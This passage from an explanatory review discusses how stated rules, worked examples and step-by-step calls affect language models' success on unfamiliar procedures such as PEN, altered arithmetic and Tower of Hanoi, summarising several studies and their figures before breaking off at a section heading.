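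O'Brien and colleagues also found out why the models searched so badly. When they swapped the meanings of familiar signs, Qwen2.5 72B got about 29 per cent right with eight examples. When they replaced the signs with arbitrary letters, so that 5 + 4 became 5 A 4, it got 96 per cent. The operations were no harder to discover with familiar signs, but the model kept returning to the signs' usual meanings. Stating the rule helps here because it directs the model to a candidate it would otherwise consider late or not at all.

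PEN's nonsense words have no usual meaning to overcome, but its misleading patterns make a solver unlikely to think of the real rule early. To find that rule, the solver has to abandon a visible pattern for one that passes through words missing from the answer.

### Does longer reasoning improve the search?

Jin, Zhang and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) that models with a long chain of thought are worse at induction, even though they have room to propose and test many rules.

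Researchers invented variants of chess, poker, blackjack and a dice game in which some rules were standard and others were hidden and unusual. Four reasoning models and four non-reasoning models read short records of play and had to write down the rules. The chess part had 225 records, usually with 10 to 12 moves each. Most models identified the standard rules more than 90 per cent of the time. On one of the unusual chess rules, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55 and 65 per cent, while the reasoning models from the same companies scored below 25 per cent.

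In a poker example, the hidden rule was that five consecutive primes beat three of a kind. GPT-4o's guess was that a special pattern, probably based on primes, could beat three of a kind. The reasoning model o3 ran for more than two and a half minutes, and its answer was that the hand with more distinct ranks wins.

The researchers read failed chains of thought from three of the reasoning models. The most common fault was doing arithmetic on things that are not quantities, such as card suits or chess pieces, which accounted for 40 to 61 per cent of the failures, depending on the model and game. In other chains, the models generalised from too few cases or invented rules with no support in the record. The models searched among the wrong candidate rules and did not check them properly.

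Jin and colleagues explain this with a simple model of reasoning. At each step, the solver moves its current belief in the direction suggested by its latest sub-question. A good sub-question moves the belief closer to the truth, a bad one moves it further away, and every step adds some noise. They argue that error first falls and then rises as the chain gets longer. But if all steps are the same size and all sub-questions are equally good, shrinking error and accumulating noise cannot produce this U shape by themselves, because total error moves steadily towards a fixed level. The later rise has to come from an extra term for variation in the quality of the sub-questions. The theory shows how long reasoning could increase error, but not that it usually does.

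There are also reasons to doubt the comparison. The DeepSeek reasoning model was a 32-billion-parameter version of R1, compared with the far larger V3, and the reasoning models from Alibaba and xAI were also small. Size cannot explain o3's poor result, but the scoring might contribute to it. GPT-4o, one of the models being tested, judged whether each proposed rule had the same logic as the true one, and it could be more likely to accept a vague guess about primes than a precise but wrong rule.

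In InductionBench and *MatheMagic*, by contrast, o3-mini and GPT-5 scored well above the models without reasoning. Reasoning probably helps when a model considers suitable candidate rules and can check them exactly, as it can with strings and sums, but it may hurt when the model elaborates on an unsuitable initial idea. Jin and colleagues made the models list the relevant pieces or cards, propose rules, and then test those rules on new cases. Together with worked examples and a limit of 1,000 tokens, this raised accuracy on several unusual rules in chess and dice by 20 to 40 per cent.

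### Examples of the parts

If a model fails because it lacks the right building blocks, showing it examples of each one separately might help. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 openly available models and nine tasks that each combine two simple operations. In one task, an asterisk before two words means "replace each word with its opposite", and a hash sign after them means "swap the words". With both signs, "Rich Humble" becomes "Proud Poor".

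Each prompt mixed examples of the two single operations with examples of the combination. More examples of the combination improved the results, but more examples of the single operations usually made them worse. For instance, Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5 per cent when the number of examples for each operation rose from two to 30.

The models often carried out only one of the two operations, and did so more often when the prompt contained more examples of that operation. They seemed to treat the new question as another case of whichever task it resembled, without recognising that it combined two tasks. Results improved when the researchers rewrote each simple example as a combined example with one step missing, which showed where in the procedure the operation belonged.

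Most of these models had no reasoning training, so the effect may be weaker in current reasoning models. Still, the effect helps to explain why the search program for PEN succeeded. The program received its building blocks as actions it could put in any order. A prompt with examples of copying and matching would only have contained evidence about those actions, and a model would still have had to work out that they belong together. A description of PEN makes explicit that the match determines where to go and the neighbour is what to write.

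### How many examples is a description worth?

*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) defines a description's effective sample size as the number of additional examples that would reduce a predictor's error as much as the description does. For example, if a predictor makes the same average error with a description and 4 examples as it does with 14 examples and no description, the description's effective sample size is 10.

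They calculate this value for linear regression, where the solver has to estimate *d* hidden weights for each task. Each example shows *d* random inputs and an output, which is the weighted sum of the inputs plus some noise. The inputs and the noise all have variance 1. A description gives a guess at every weight. The guesses have random errors with variance 1/*c*, where *c* is the description's precision, so a larger *c* means a more specific description.

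If the solver has a reliable description but no examples, the best it can do is use the guesses as they are. Each weight then adds 1/*c* to the expected squared error, for a total of *d*/*c*.

Now suppose the solver has *t* examples, no description, and almost no idea of the weights beforehand. If the examples revealed every weight equally well, the expected error would be *d*/*t*. But random inputs reveal some combinations of weights better than others, and the badly revealed ones push the average up. The exact value is *d*/(*t* − *d* − 1), provided that *t* is larger than *d* + 1. The description is worth as many examples as it takes to make the two errors equal:

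*d*/*c* = *d*/(*t* − *d* − 1), and therefore *t* = *c* + *d* + 1.

With five weights and a precision of 100, a typical guess for a weight is off by 0.1. The description is then as useful as 100 + 5 + 1 = 106 examples, since either one gives an expected error of 0.05.

By contrast, a description that covers only part of the task can be worth more after examples have supplied the rest. If it gives precise guesses for three of the five weights, it is worth 3.2 examples at first, because the two unknown weights cause most of the error. After 100 examples, which are enough to estimate the other two, it is worth 44. The description of PEN is also partial, since it doesn't specify which neighbour to write down. Examples can show which one, and the rest of the description may then be worth more.

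The regression theory applies to PEN only by analogy. It assumes a perfect statistician who considers all possible weights at once and never has to search for the right kind of rule. It therefore measures the information in a description but not how much the description helps a model search.

We can still apply the definition of effective sample size to any solver, as long as we compare the solver with itself. On *MatheMagic*, the stated rule was worth about 64 examples to GPT-5 and more than 512 to GPT-4o-mini. The search program learned PEN from one example, so a description could replace at most that one. o1-preview scored 70 per cent on PEN with the description and eight examples, and zero with the eight examples alone. Without the description, it would need more than eight examples to reach 70 per cent, but nobody has measured how many more, or whether any number would be enough. The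 examples contain the same information for the search program and o1-preview, so the difference in how many they need comes from the difficulty of the search.

### Descriptions that may be wrong

The calculation changes if the description might belong to another task. Suppose the weights vary around zero across tasks, with a variance of 10. With no information, the solver's best guess is zero for each of the five weights, and its expected error is 5 × 10 = 50. Suppose the solver then receives a perfectly precise description that has a 10 per cent chance of belonging to another task.

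The best prediction averages over the two possibilities, which means using 90 per cent of each suggested weight. If the description is relevant, the solver is then slightly off, with an expected error of 0.5. If it is irrelevant, the solver is following meaningless numbers, and the expected error is 90.5. The overall error is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 90.5 = 9.5.

Making the description more specific cannot reduce this error, because the description is already perfectly precise. Each of the first few examples determines roughly one combination of weights and removes about 10 from the initial error of 50. Because of the noise, it takes slightly more than four examples to match the description, or about 4.7 according to Nguyen and colleagues. A 10 per cent chance of irrelevance therefore lowers the value of a description with a precision of 100 from 106 examples to fewer than five.

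Examples can restore most of that value, because the description can be checked against them. After 100 examples, the same unreliable description is worth another 83.5 examples.

However, the figure of 4.7 depends on how regression scores errors. Squared error weights large mistakes heavily, so one bad description in ten dominates the average. Under PEN's all-or-nothing scoring, a solver following a description that has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong could still be right 90 per cent of the time without any examples.

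### How language models use a stated description

Nguyen and colleagues then tested six language models on a simpler version of the problem, in which the model estimates a single hidden average from a few noisy numbers. The description was one sentence that gave a likely value for the average and stated how precise it was. In the most specific condition, it was as informative as 36 of the numbers. If such a description suggests 510 and two observed numbers average 580, the ideal estimate is

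(36 × 510 + 2 × 580) / 38 ≈ 514.

A solver that trusted the two numbers too much would end up well above that.

Five of the models ran both with and without reasoning. Without it, each got less than a third as much from the description as an ideal predictor, which got the equivalent of 34.6 examples. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B predicted almost as accurately as the ideal. Claude Haiku 5.5, which ran only with reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b were less accurate. Haiku did poorly when it had a single observed number, and gpt-oss-20b made arithmetic mistakes.

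The models might have done well just because the suggested values were good, without using the stated precision. To check, the researchers kept the same suggestions but described them as much less precise. The benefit fell to 13.7 examples for the ideal predictor and to between 11 and 14 for GPT-6 Sol, Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B, so the models were evidently using the stated precision.

In another condition, the prompt warned that the description had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and in some cases the numbers did contradict it. The ideal predictor's benefit was then 5.0 examples, while a predictor that never revised its trust in the description would get only 0.3. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 matched the ideal, and Haiku 5.5 achieved about two thirds of it. Without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 got a benefit of about 1 example. Reasoning therefore helped models notice when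 a description and its examples disagreed, at least when the prompt had warned them that this could happen.

These results may explain why the description of PEN helped o1-preview so much and GPT-4 so little. A model has to work through a description to benefit from it, and o1-preview had more practice at this. But combining two estimates takes one line of arithmetic, while PEN takes a dozen moves that depend on each other, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference this explains.

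A correct description can lower a model's score even when it gets the model to try to follow the right procedure. In one of *MatheMagic*'s tasks, the solver rotates the digits of each number, which often changes nothing. For example, 52 rotated by two places is still 52. Ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer to 65 per cent of these questions. With examples alone, Qwen2.5 72B mostly used ordinary arithmetic and did fairly well without learning the rule. It did worse once the prompt stated the rule, possibly because it then expected every answer to look unusual.

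### Different routes inside the model

A description might be a compact substitute for examples, leading the model to the same internal representation of the task. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) looked for this shared representation in small Llama models. They used about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, and presented each through either examples or an instruction.

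The researchers focused on attention heads, which pass information between positions in the text. They recorded each head's average output while the model did a task correctly. Then they inserted that output into a prompt that did not convey the task, such as one with the example answers shuffled, and measured whether the right answer became more likely. The 20 most effective heads supplied a "function vector", a pattern that could be added to the model's activity to make it perform the task. In the best models, vectors from instructions raised accuracy from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent on prompts with neither examples nor instructions.

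The models relied on mostly different heads for examples and instructions. Only seven of the top 20 were the same in the two versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, and four in the two versions of an 8-billion-parameter one. Two random sets of 20 from the roughly 1,000 heads in the larger model would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap is more than coincidence, but it is far too small to indicate a common mechanism.

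Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which fits the common practice of putting a description and examples in one prompt. Some of the benefit may have come from the stronger intervention, because adding the same vector twice sometimes did about as well. The method could also have missed a shared representation elsewhere in the model. The models already knew the capitals and only had to recognise the task. For a new procedure like PEN, we can say only that a description need not affect a model in the same way as more examples.

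### When examples lower the score

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that few-shot prompts consistently lowered the model's performance, and recommends describing the problem directly. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested whether bad examples caused this by using high-quality worked solutions that R1 had written. Accuracy still fell as they added more.

*The Curse of CoT* (2025) suggests that, for language models in general, writing out reasoning weakens the influence of the examples by putting a long stretch of text between them and the answer. Performance improved substantially when the researchers placed the reasoning before the examples, so that the answer followed the examples directly. This could explain why examples stop helping, but not why a model would do better without them.

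These findings seem to conflict with GPT-5's steady improvement on *MatheMagic* and with the benefit that o1-preview got from worked solutions to PEN. Much of the difference probably comes from the purpose of the examples. A model can already interpret a maths contest problem, so worked solutions to other problems add little that it needs and may lead it to imitate an unsuitable method. In altered arithmetic, the examples are the only evidence of what the question means. R1's results therefore don't show that reasoning models should never see examples of an unfamiliar procedure.

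Wang and colleagues also made worked examples useful again by having the model extract explicit lessons from them, then use those lessons to solve the new problem. GPT-4.1's score on the 2025 AIME rose by 14 per cent, and o1-mini's score on AIME problems rose by 2.7 per cent. In effect, the model writes its own description first. On PEN, this could work only if the model could find the rule in the examples, and o1-preview could not find it when given eight.

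## Why does giving the algorithm raise scores on some tasks and not on others?

Stating the rule of PEN raised o1-preview's score from 0 to 70 per cent. In other experiments, giving models a complete algorithm hardly changed their scores. The effect depends on what limited the model's score. The model may have lacked the procedure, set out its working badly, or made a mistake while carrying out a procedure it already had.

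### Column addition as a worked prompt

Two years before o1, *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (Zhou, Nova and colleagues, 2022) showed how much a detailed algorithm could help Codex, an OpenAI coding model without reasoning training. The paper's method, algorithmic prompting, is a very thorough kind of decomposition prompt. It gives the model a few solved examples that show every step of the algorithm and explain where each value comes from.

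The tests covered three kinds of arithmetic and parity, which asks whether a list of ones and zeros contains an odd or even number of ones. The table compares the prompt that gives the algorithm with the best of the simpler prompts or, for parity, with random guessing.

| Task | Simpler prompt or guessing | Algorithmic prompt | Errors cut by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50.0% | 95.0% | 10 |
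| Addition | 9.5% | 90.5% | 9.5 |
| Multiplication | 5.5% | 79.7% | 4.7 |
| Subtraction | 16.7% | 65.6% | 2.4 |

Codex applied the procedure to addition problems with 19-digit answers, although the answers in the prompt's three examples had at most five digits.

Detailed working helped because brief working is ambiguous. In the sum 182 + 376, working from the right, 2 + 6 produces no carry and 8 + 7 produces a carry of 1. This fits the real rule, which is to carry when the digits add up to more than 9, but it also fits "carry when one of the digits is odd" and "carry in the second column". Accuracy was extremely low when prompts showed only the digits and carries, and rose when they included the calculation behind each carry.

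They also removed an operation that was difficult for Codex. Column addition requires finding the right digit at a different position each time. The final prompt instead copied out the remaining digits at every step, so Codex always took the last one. Thomm and colleagues later did something similar for GPT-4 on PERM by numbering the words in the row.

Zhou and colleagues put errors into the worked steps to check that Codex was following them. Accuracy fell only slightly when a minority of the steps contained an error, but almost to zero when every step did. Codex was evidently copying the procedure in the prompt even when it was wrong. By contrast, earlier researchers had found that shuffling the answers in ordinary solved examples made little difference.

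Codex's training data almost certainly included the rules of column addition, so the prompt probably didn't teach it a new rule. When a prompt explained the procedure without working through any examples, accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Codex did better with a layout that broke the work into steps it could do reliably. A reasoning model already writes out its working, so it may gain less from this layout.

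### Tower of Hanoi with the algorithm supplied

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) got the opposite result with reasoning models. One of their puzzles was Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of *N* disks, with the largest at the bottom, from one of three pegs to another. The solver must move one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

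The standard solution is recursive, meaning that it solves the puzzle by solving smaller versions of it. To move *N* disks, the solver moves the top *N* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target, and then moves the *N* − 1 disks on top of it. If *T*(*N*) is the number of moves, then

*T*(*N*) = 2*T*(*N* − 1) + 1, which gives *T*(*N*) = 2<sup>*N*</sup> − 1.

Three disks take seven moves, eight take 255, and ten take 1,023.

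The other three puzzles were River Crossing, Blocks World and Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding and jumping. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini each attempted each puzzle size 25 times. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. The models had no tools and had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. One illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

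Every reasoning model's accuracy fell to nearly zero as the puzzles got larger. On Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Adding an algorithm to the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping did not improve accuracy, and the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. The researchers had expected the algorithm to help, since following a procedure should take much less work than devising one.

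The models' use of reasoning tokens also rose with puzzle size at first, then fell near the point where accuracy collapsed, although the models mostly had plenty of their token budget left. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models are fundamentally limited in carrying out exact steps, and that their reasoning does not scale properly with problem difficulty.

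### The reply about output limits

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and argued that the failures came mainly from the experiment's design.

Part of the argument was about answer length. Each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens and 13 take about 82,000, which exceeds the 64,000-token limit. The limit was a fair objection to the results on the largest puzzles, and the revised paper leaves out everything above 12 disks. But an eight-disk answer needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models cut their answers short. One model wrote that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long.

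Stopping early cannot be the whole explanation, because an illegal move is an error whether or not the model would have finished the list. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

The objection to River Crossing was stronger. In this puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists, yet the original experiment counted the models' answers as failures. The revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Most of the result still holds, because the models were already failing with three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves.

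Lawsen also asked models to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of listing every move themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 reportedly did so with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen does not give the number of trials or exact scores, and says in a footnote that the budget did not allow enough runs for a strong statistical test.

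The comment is weak evidence for other reasons too. A later version corrects mistakes in its token calculations and credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen later said the comment had started as a joke. The River Crossing objection still holds, because anyone can check it, but the program test needs a proper replication.

Even if its result is right, the program test measures something different from the original experiment. A model that writes the standard recursive program for Tower of Hanoi shows that it knows the algorithm, but a computer carries out the 32,767 moves. Shojaee and colleagues also think that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. Both sides therefore have reason to believe that the models already knew how to solve Tower of Hanoi, in which case the algorithm in the prompt gave them no new information.

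### Why the collapse looks so sudden

Each additional disk in the Tower of Hanoi slightly more than doubles the number of moves. If a model makes every move with the same accuracy, doubling the moves squares its chance of finishing without a mistake. A success rate of 80 per cent would drop to about 64 per cent with one more disk, then to 41, 17 and 3 per cent as three more are added.

DeepSeek-R1 solved Tower of Hanoi with eight disks 18.2 per cent of the time. A model with a constant accuracy of 99.33 per cent per move would get about the same score, since the solution takes 255 moves and 0.9933<sup>255</sup> ≈ 0.18. The table shows what that hypothetical model would score with other numbers of disks.

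| Disks | Moves | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 6 | 63 | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

If R1 made an error once in every 150 moves, all 25 samples with nine disks would fail about 43 per cent of the time. Its collapse at nine disks therefore doesn't require any sudden loss of ability.

The same arithmetic makes the puzzle a poor way to measure how much an algorithm helps. If the algorithm had halved the error rate per move, the models would have solved puzzles with only one more disk. With 25 samples, a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The experiment could detect a large improvement, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

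Shojaee and colleagues partly rebut this explanation. A language model usually picks each token with some randomness, so a long answer gives it many chances to pick a wrong one. When they removed the randomness by making R1 always choose the most likely token, its accuracy collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. This shows that unlucky choices were not the main cause. But the most likely token can also be wrong, so mistakes can still accumulate over a long answer.

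A constant error rate does not explain all of the results, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. Its error rate seems to have been higher on the larger puzzle even at the start. The drop in reasoning tokens could be one reason, since a model that writes out fewer steps has to do more of the work without a written record.

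### Locating the bottleneck

A simple formula shows when an algorithm should help. Let *r* be the probability that a model uses the right procedure without being told, and let *e* be the probability that it then carries the procedure out without a mistake. Its score is *r* × *e*. Suppose that a description makes the model certain to use the right procedure but does not affect how well it carries it out. The score then rises to *e*, and the gain is

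*e* − *r* × *e* = (1 − *r*) × *e*.

Giving the algorithm raises scores a lot only if the model is unlikely to find the procedure itself but likely to execute it. On PEN, o1-preview almost never found the rule by itself (*r* close to 0) but could usually follow it (*e* about 0.7). GPT-4 could not find the rule either, but the description did not help because GPT-4 could almost never follow it (*e* close to 0).

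On Tower of Hanoi, *r* was probably close to 1, so giving the algorithm could hardly raise scores at any size. Past the size where scores collapse, *r* hardly matters. With nine disks and *e* at 3 per cent, even a model that knew the algorithm only half the time would gain less than two points from being told it. Scores that stay near zero on the largest puzzles are therefore no evidence about whether the model needed the algorithm.

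Checker Jumping needs a different explanation, because slips in a long execution are unlikely to be the cause of failure there. The models were already failing with four checkers of each colour, where the solution takes only 24 moves. At its estimated accuracy per move on Tower of Hanoi, R1 would complete 24 moves without error about 85 per cent of the time. A supplied algorithm also ought to help more than on Tower of Hanoi, because Checker Jumping is less familiar. Shojaee and colleagues included it to answer the objection that models had memorised Tower of Hanoi.

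The algorithm in the Checker Jumping prompt, though, only described a search in which the model tries every checker in turn, checks whether the move is legal, and backtracks from dead ends. The ordinary prompt already gave the rules for legal moves, so the algorithm added little except the advice to search, and the model still had to find out which moves led to the goal. A direct strategy exists, and *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzle solutions, includes one in its prompts. Without a test of this kind on the same models, the Checker Jumping result does not show that reasoning models fail to benefit from a direct strategy for an unfamiliar puzzle.

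A prompt can also change *e*, although the formula assumes it doesn't. Zhou and colleagues improved Codex's arithmetic mostly by raising *e*, using a layout that avoided operations the model did poorly. The Tower of Hanoi prompt gave the recursive algorithm as pseudocode, an informal version of a program, but included no worked example, so in this report's terms it was a description and not a decomposition. The recursive form is also awkward to follow by hand, because the solver has to remember which smaller puzzles are unfinished.

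An easier method for the Tower of Hanoi is to move the smallest disk on every other move, always to the next peg in the same direction. On the moves between, the solver makes the only legal move that does not use the smallest disk. The solver needs to know only the current position, the direction, and whether the smallest disk moves next. Shojaee and colleagues did not test this method, so we don't know whether giving it to the models would have delayed the collapse in accuracy.

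Almost any result can be explained afterwards by choosing a different bottleneck, so the explanation is useful only if *r* and *e* can be estimated separately. Asking a model for a program gives some evidence about *r*, since a computer executes the program. For example, GPT-4's programs for PEN were mostly wrong even with the description. To estimate *e*, researchers can give a model the whole plan and measure how far it gets.

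### How far can a model follow a given plan?

Sinha and colleagues measured the largest number of steps of their running-sum task that each model could complete in one response with at least 80 per cent accuracy. The prompt for this task names every entry to look up. The last column of the table shows the error rate per step that would produce each model's result if every step were equally reliable.

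| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The models all had the same complete plan, so the 18-fold difference between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from how well they executed it. But running sums are easier than Tower of Hanoi in one respect, because a model can add the numbers in separate groups and combine the totals, while each Hanoi move depends on the position left by the previous one.

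Real error rates also vary. In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models one entry at a time over many turns and replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. Models without reasoning, including larger ones, then made more mistakes at turn 100, and their mistakes increased with the share of wrong answers. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show this effect, possibly because they worked out each turn without looking back at their earlier answers.

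The researchers apply this to *The Illusion of Thinking*. They argue that the models clearly had the plan for Tower of Hanoi, because they followed it correctly for many moves before going wrong, and that their failures were failures of execution, not reasoning. *The Illusion of Thinking* counts carrying out logical steps as part of reasoning, so the disagreement is partly about what "reasoning" means. Both sides can agree that the models made mistakes in following a known procedure, but they disagree about whether that is a reason to doubt the models' other abilities.

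The evidence favours Sinha and colleagues on Tower of Hanoi. A model that can write a correct program for a puzzle and begin the solution correctly has not failed to understand it. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) completed more than a million Hanoi moves by splitting the work into small pieces. But Sinha and colleagues' explanation does not extend to River Crossing, where the models went wrong at about move 4, which looks more like a failure to find a plan.

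*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well newer open models execute the steps they are given. Each prompt gave two numbers and a list of arithmetic steps, such as "add the first two results" or "divide the fourth by the second". The average accuracy of 15 models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5, fell from 63 per cent with five steps to 20 per cent with 95 steps.

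The models often left out steps or gave no answer. When they showed their working, the share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89 to 28 per cent. Accuracy also dropped by about 24 points when a step could use results from up to seven steps earlier instead of only the latest one. A procedure can therefore become harder to execute without getting longer, because the model has to keep track of more.

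These averages make current models look worse than they are. The 15 models include some with only a few billion parameters, and two of the 7-billion-parameter models scored close to zero even on short procedures. Some of the procedures also consist only of multiplication, and multiplying by 50 ninety times gives a 153-digit number. In such cases, a wrong answer may mean that the model is bad at handling huge numbers, not that it lost track of the steps.

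### The same number of steps with very different scores

If length alone caused the collapse on Tower of Hanoi, the same models should fail on other procedures of similar length. Sun, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) provide a way to check this in *L0-Reasoning Bench*. They gave 20 models simple Python programs and asked them to write down each step of running the program. Each line of the answer gives the program's line number and the new value of any variable that changes. The prompt also contained four complete examples of the same program running on other inputs, so it was a decomposition prompt.

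The programs came in four groups of 500, averaging 13, 80, 164 and 246 steps. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right. Across the four groups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning scored 95.1 per cent, o1 92.0 and DeepSeek-R1 91.5. GPT-4o, without reasoning, scored 76.4. Accuracy generally fell as the programs got longer. QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model, dropped from above 95 per cent in the shortest group to 82 in the longest.

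R1 solved at least 66 per cent of the programs in the longest group. It failed on 8.5 per cent of all the programs, and the longest group is a quarter of the total, so even if every failure had been in that group, it would have failed on 34 per cent of it. The same calculation gives Claude at least 80 per cent. Yet R1 solved only 18.2 per cent of the Hanoi puzzles with eight disks, which take about as many steps as the longest programs.

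Length is therefore not the whole explanation. Many program steps are easier than a Hanoi move, and some require only the next line number. Differences between the prompts probably mattered too. The program prompt showed complete worked examples, and its format required the model to write down each new value. A Hanoi answer records which disk moved and where, but not what is now on each peg, so the model has to reconstruct the position or keep track of it in its reasoning.

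If this is right, a worked decomposition could still help a reasoning model that already knows the algorithm, by making execution more reliable. Some direct evidence for this comes from a model without reasoning training. When Sun and colleagues raised the number of worked examples from two to 32, the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 49 to 75 per cent on the shortest programs. On the longest, it rose from 28 per cent with two examples to 39 with eight, then fell to 23 with 32. The prompt with 32 examples was about 100,000 tokens long, still within the model's limit. More examples can therefore help, but they also make the prompt longer and harder for the model to use.

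### A limit of about 30 steps?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, report a much shorter limit. They tested 12 models, the newest being Claude Opus 4.5, on rearranging a row of items into a target order by swapping neighbours. Accuracy fell below 50 per cent once the shortest solution reached 19 to 31 swaps, depending on the model. They think this happens because language models retrieve information from earlier text less reliably with every step.

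The prompt gave the starting order, the target and the permitted swaps, but the model had to find the sequence itself, so this did not test how well it could execute a supplied plan. In one condition, the prompt also gave the number of swaps in the shortest solution, but not which swaps to make. This raised accuracy by an average of 5.7 points on problems that took more than 20 swaps.

A solver can reach the target in the fewest possible swaps by repeatedly swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order relative to the target. This method, called bubble sort, was probably in the models' training data, but nobody checked whether they used it. Stating it in the prompt would have shown how much of the difficulty came from planning.

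The other evidence for a built-in limit is also thin. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 shortest solutions, and its accuracy on the harder problems rose only from 18.4 to 19.3 per cent. They take this as a sign that training cannot remove the limit, but one small model is weak evidence about language models in general. They also capped visible answers at 8,192 tokens and ran o3 and o3-mini at medium effort.

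R1's score crossed 50 per cent at 29 swaps in this test, but it could correctly write out program runs of well over 100 steps. GPT-5's 2,176-step sums are also evidence against a general limit of about 30 steps, although a running total is much easier to track than a row of 16 items. The range from 19 to 31 describes these models' performance on these problems, which combines planning and execution.

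### Current models

No one appears to have published a test that gives the strongest models of late 2026 the plan. GPT-5's 2025 result, the longest single-response run in the tests described here, is best read as a minimum for what current models can do. The puzzle size at which models collapse on Tower of Hanoi also seems to have risen. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini solved 73 per cent of a range of Hanoi puzzles without any special method.

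As models get better at executing algorithms, supplying one should still help little on a long but familiar puzzle, because the model already knows what to do. On a short task with an obscure rule, the gain should approach 1 − *r* as *e* approaches 1, so the description remains useful for as long as the model cannot find the rule by itself.

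## What changes when each step is put to the model in a separate call?

A decomposition prompt shows a model how to divide up a task, but the model still does the whole task in one response. It has to keep track of its place in the plan, and it can depart from the plan. A program can instead enforce the division by sending the model one sub-task at a time, each in a separate call (one request and its response), and storing the intermediate results between calls.

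Experiments that put each step of Tower of Hanoi to the model in a separate call have had very different results. In two, models still failed at about eight disks or fewer. In another, a small model without reasoning training solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves.

### One pass through the loop

The 20-disk run comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues. Each call gives the model the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy of alternating between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk.

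Suppose four disks start on the left peg. In the first call, the model moves the smallest disk to the middle peg and writes the resulting position. The program keeps only the move and the position from the response. In the second call, the model is told that the smallest disk has just moved, so it moves disk 2 to the right peg. In the third call, it moves the smallest disk onto disk 2, and the loop continues until the 15th move.

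The program fills in a template, extracts the answer, accepts or rejects it, and repeats. It doesn't work out any moves, but it does store the position, which the model has to track itself in a single long response. On PEN, a similar program could store the current word, so the model would only have to find a match and read off its neighbour.

### Splitting alone does not change the odds

If errors are independent and never corrected, a model with accuracy *p* per step gets all *L* steps right with probability *p*<sup>*L*</sup>, whether the steps are in one call or in hundreds. The eight-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 255 moves, so a model needs 99.73 per cent accuracy per move for an even chance of solving it. With twenty disks, the puzzle takes 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and the model can average only about one error in 1.5 million moves for the same chance.

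Under these assumptions, separate calls can help only by raising *p* or by letting the program catch an error before the next step uses it. They might raise *p* because a short call contains none of the model's earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns from the conversation made models without reasoning less prone to repeat their errors. But the model now has to write out the new position every time, and one miscopied position can make all the later steps wrong.

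Errors at different steps are often not independent. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), which splits tax decisions into five sub-tasks, points out that multiplying the step accuracies can therefore give too low or too high an estimate of how many cases are entirely right. With five steps at 90 per cent each, the product is 59 per cent, but the actual share would be 90 per cent if all the errors fell on the same tenth of the cases, and 50 per cent if no case had more than one error.

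### Two experiments in which models still collapsed

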